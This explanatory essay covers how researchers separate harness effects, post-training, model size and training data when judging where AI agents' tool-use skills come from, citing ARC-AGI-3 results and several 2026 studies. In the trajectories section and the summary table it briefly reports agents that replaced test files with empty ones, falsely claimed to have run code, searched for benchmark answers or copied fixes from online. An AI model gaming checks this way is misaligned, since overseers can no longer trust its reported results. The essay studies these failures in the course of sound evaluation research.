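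*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models trained to use tools scored the same as the original models on standard benchmarks without the tools. The two results don't really conflict, because standard benchmarks test general abilities rather than the task the tool handled.

### Changing the tool's form

If a model fails with a tool, the tool's design may be at fault. Developers can check by giving the agent the same capabilities through differently designed tools, as Xu, Saghir and colleagues did with their six designs for repairing software. *Don’t Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2026) describes a method that renames tools to fit the naming patterns a small model learned in pretraining. Accuracy improved by up to 17% without retraining, so some of the earlier failures came from the tools' names.

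This test is better at finding a bad interface than at finding where a skill came from, because earlier practice may favour one design.

### One model in two harnesses

A developer can also change the whole harness without changing the model's parameters. In September 2026 the foundation ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people.

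ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction). "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

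| Effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The second harness added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort, and it was cheaper at every setting.

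Neither harness gave the model any information about the games. OpenAI had explained the likely mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under the official harness, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from using the set-up that produces higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way.

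Astra's score rose about 37 points, from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but some of that gain came from training and harness together. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Provider Adapter reproduces conditions that post-training had prepared the model for. The model also improved greatly with the harness held fixed, since Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* understates that improvement in its headline. The article does make a good point about the press coverage, its own included, which compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two scores came from different harnesses.

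ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness score is better for comparing models, and the other score is better for predicting what users of OpenAI's products will see.

### Comparing checkpoints before and after post-training

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so they can run the same tasks before and after each stage. For example, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone, on about 6,000 examples, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

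However, the size of the gain can depend heavily on the harness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, used one method to train the smaller Qwen3.5-4B through four coding harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 22.6 points with Codex, 6.2 with Pi, 4.8 with Claude Code and 0.6 with Qwen Code. Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, reports that the model went from 3.8% to 26.4% with Codex and from 34.6% to 35.2% with Qwen Code. He thinks it learned to use an unfamiliar harness with Codex and had little to learn with Qwen Code. Someone who had tested only with Codex might well have concluded that reinforcement learning taught the model to repair software, when it could already do so in a harness it knew.

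*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in each of four harnesses. Averaged over the versions, the share of tasks solved ranged from 2.14% in the worst harness to 9.27% in the best. Averaged over the harnesses, it ranged only from 5.55% for the version before any of this training to 6.46% for the best version. In a fifth harness not used in training, the gains from reinforcement learning were too small to distinguish from zero. The model solved so few tasks that a real improvement would have been hard to see, so I wouldn't expect the same ratio of harness effect to training effect in a strong model trained for longer.

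Researchers can compare the two checkpoints' internal activity as well as their scores. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning using a crosscoder, a small network that describes two models' internal activity with a shared set of features. They report that a compact set of features specific to the trained version mediates its tool calls. This is close to the evidence of internal reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, though it comes from one small model.

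None of these comparisons reveals how the "before" model got its abilities, a problem that also arose with Beam's early command-line skills.

### Varying size, with a measure that credits the right thing

Testing whether an ability comes from scale requires models of several sizes trained on the same data with the same method, several training runs at each size, and a score that gives partial credit. Zhang and colleagues used two sizes, and most studies have one training run per size.

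Partial credit may reward the wrong thing. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two Spanish-language cybersecurity models of the same basic design, with 0.66 billion and 1.1 billion parameters. A benchmark that looked for keywords gave them almost identical scores for tool use, 0.660 and 0.650. Santillana then gave each model prompts from its own training examples and checked whether it wrote a well-formed tool call with sensible inputs. The smaller model did so in all six cases, and the larger one never did. The benchmark had given the larger model credit for mentioning tools in ordinary prose.

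The probability that the model assigned to the marker that opens a tool call was a better smooth measure. Where a call should have started, the larger model gave the marker a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Santillana tracked this probability across 38 saved checkpoints and found that it had once been far higher, until a phase of training on mostly web text cut it nearly a millionfold. Someone comparing only final scores would have concluded that the larger model had never begun to learn the skill.

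The bigger model did worse here. Santillana attributes this to the smaller model's training text, about 65% of which was code and technical material, but he calls the comparison "a natural experiment, not an ablation" because the two models also differed in size and in the amount and order of their training.

### Trying unfamiliar tools

A model that can use a tool absent from its training has learned something more general than one procedure. Meta claimed this ability for its chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), calling it "tool use emergence". The paper shows the model using several tools in sequence after reading about them, although Meta had never trained it to use tools. However, this is a single example, and the pretraining text almost certainly included many programs that call functions. *ToolAlpaca* (2023) tried to engineer the same general ability in small models by fine-tuning them on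 a highly varied set of simulated tools.

Testers have to be careful about what they count as unfamiliar. Santillana also tested the models on 238 prompts with names and numbers they hadn't seen, but the tools were familiar, so success shows less than it would with a new tool.

The test should also include requests that need no tool. When a question merely mentioned a known software flaw or a shell command, Santillana's smaller model answered without calling a tool only 9% of the time. His larger model, which he had by then retrained, did so only 17% of the time. If every question had needed a tool, this habit of calling one would have looked like good judgement.

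For commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't see, testers can invent a tool, like the made-up archive suggested earlier.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training text can search it for examples of the skill. For instance, counting the Wayback Machine addresses in the text would show whether a model had much chance to learn their pattern.

But a match only shows that the model had the opportunity to learn the ability. Santillana's larger model was trained on about six billion tokens of dedicated tool-use data and still didn't call tools. The smaller model did, although only about 0.1% of its training text was in the form of instructions. A search for tool examples would have wrongly suggested that the larger model was the one that called tools.

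A developer's training plan can be misleading too. Santillana planned a mixture of 23% code and 10% instructions for the smaller model. The actual shares were about 65% and 0.1%, because the small collections ran out early and the software kept drawing on the large ones.

Finding no match in the training data proves little, since the same procedure may appear there in different words or in another programming language. The decisive experiment is to delete the matching text and train the model again. Researchers can do this with small models, but a company is unlikely to retrain a large one just to find out where a single skill came from.

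### Reading the trajectories

The record of an agent's steps can show who or what supplied each one. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, that let it write and run its own programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. The record shows that the model wrote these tools itself, but it can't show whether Astra would have written them without reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

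Trajectories also expose false successes. Lambert mentions agents that, during training on command-line tasks, replaced the test files with ones that did nothing.

It's harder to tell from a trajectory whether a step mattered. Cui and colleagues cite studies of agents that crop and enlarge images, in which the tool's results often had little effect on the final answer. In one study, replacing the crops with placeholder text worked about as well. Someone reading a trajectory in which the model enlarges a licence plate and then names the right town would naturally assume that the enlarged image had helped. To find out, researchers have to replace the tool's result with a useless one, as Gehring and colleagues did with test results.

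### Eliciting before calling an ability absent

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester hasn't brought it out. Elicitation means trying better prompts, tools or light extra training before concluding that the ability is missing. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score, which is a good reason to try elicitation. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on the same benchmark, and it's now hard to tell how much of that low score was due to the model itself.

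One reliable success shows that an ability exists in the set-up tested, while any number of failures shows only that those attempts didn't work. A recorded failure can also come from a faulty test. Santillana recorded a short retraining of his larger model as a failure, with no correct calls in eight tries, and later found a fault in the software that had scored it.

Light training is also hard to interpret, because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Santillana later retrained the larger model for 2,202 steps, which took about 3.3 hours on one rented processor. Well-formed calls on its training examples rose from 10.0% to 95.9%. The model mostly recited those examples, but it also passed 53.6% of the 238 new prompts, against 42.8% for the smaller model. The training may have revived a skill left over from before the web-text phase, or taught it from scratch. One way to find out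 would be to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill and see whether it learns as fast.

### When size and training work together

Suppose a developer tests models of two sizes, each with and without tool training, and keeps everything else the same. The scores below are invented.

| Invented scores out of 100 | No tool training | Tool training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2 | 10 |
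| Large model | 15 | 60 |

The score rises from 2 to 60, a gain of 58 points. Size alone adds 13 points (15 − 2) and training alone adds 8 (10 − 2), for a total of 21. The other 37 points appear only when the model is both large and trained.

How much of the 58-point gain seems to come from training and how much from size depends on the order of the two steps. If the developer trains the small model first and then enlarges it, training seems to add 8 points and size 50. If the developer enlarges it first, size seems to add 13 and training 45. Both accounts fit the same four numbers. Averaging them gives 31.5 points to size and 26.5 to training, but that is a rule for splitting the credit and adds no new fact about the models.

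Whether size and training reinforce each other depends on the scale of measurement. In points, their combined gain is larger than the sum of their separate gains. In ratios, size alone multiplies the score by 7.5 and training alone by 5, so if the two effects were independent, together they would multiply it by 37.5 and give 75. The actual score is 60, so by this measure each slightly weakens the other. Schaeffer and colleagues make a related argument about jumps in test scores.

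Real results often look like the invented ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, size added almost nothing before fine-tuning and some 35 points after it. In ReTool, Feng and colleagues got almost 13 of their 40 points on the 2024 mathematics contest only by combining the interpreter with reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't a perfect grid, because every trained version also had its own supervised examples.

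A developer can still determine the effect of changing one thing from a given starting point. Adding tool training raises the large invented model's score by 45 points and the small one's by 8.

### What outsiders can see

People outside the company seldom have results for more than one cell of such a grid, because a new release usually changes the model's size, data and post-training at once, and often the harness too. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which may well be accurate but doesn't show how much each contributed. The company's Deep Research system card described the kinds of browsing task used in training, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the details of the rewards.

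Makers of open models disclose more. According to Lambert, the report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has one sentence on its reinforcement learning algorithm and about seven pages on the environments where the model practised. The report shows that both scores and the average number of steps rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in eight kinds of agent task, which is useful evidence that developers can train an agent to keep going for longer. According to the report, practice in a single harness can also make a model overfit to it, so Moonshot varied the harness.

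The report on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gives scores after successive stages of post-training. In the last stage, the model learned from several specialist versions of itself that NVIDIA had trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After learning from specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service (TauBench) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
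| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| Hard web search (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the web-search score but barely changed the software-repair score. The table starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what pretraining contributed, and it covers only one model size. NVIDIA also deleted later Git commits from the practice repositories and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't learn to look up the fix.

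Outside researchers run these tests on open models because they can't run them on commercial ones. Much of the evidence on agents comes from a single model family, Qwen, mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. How well this evidence applies to a system like Astra is unknown.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | What developers added | What pretraining supplied | What was unplanned | Strength of evidence |
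|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool | Descriptions, example calls, rewards | Continuing a demonstrated pattern; knowledge for filling in inputs | Needless follow-up questions in Beam | Strong for small models, with tools on and off |
| Web search | Search engine, browsing tasks, rewards for answers | Reading, wording queries, many remembered answers | Repeated searching | Strong for the value of search; weak for rewording and self-checking |
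| Archive lookup | Archive tools and an instruction to use them | Probably the address pattern and Git commands | Nothing shown so far | Weak; apparently no controlled test |
| Writing and running code | Selected code, an interpreter, examples, rewards | Most of the ability to write programs; some self-correction | More frequent self-correction | Strong for the interpreter; moderate for self-correction |
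| Repairing software | Commands and harness, later training on software tasks | Knowledge of code, and some of the fixes themselves | Copying fixes found online | Strong for the interface; weak for the origin of the skill |
| Combining tools | Several tools, instructions, reinforcement learning | Background knowledge, recognition of images | Particular orders of steps; false claims of running code; the search for a benchmark's answers | Weak; mostly chosen examples and company accounts |

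The main contrast is between an agent's access to the world and what it does with that access. Developers built the access in every case, and they can measure its value fairly easily by switching it off. The agent's habits in using it, such as searching again or repairing a crashed program, seem to start in pretraining or in the training examples and become common when a reward favours them. Model size matters in most of the cases, usually as a gradual gain or in combination with training. There is not yet good evidence in any of the cases of an ability that was absent in small models, appeared in large ones and surprised a careful forecaster.
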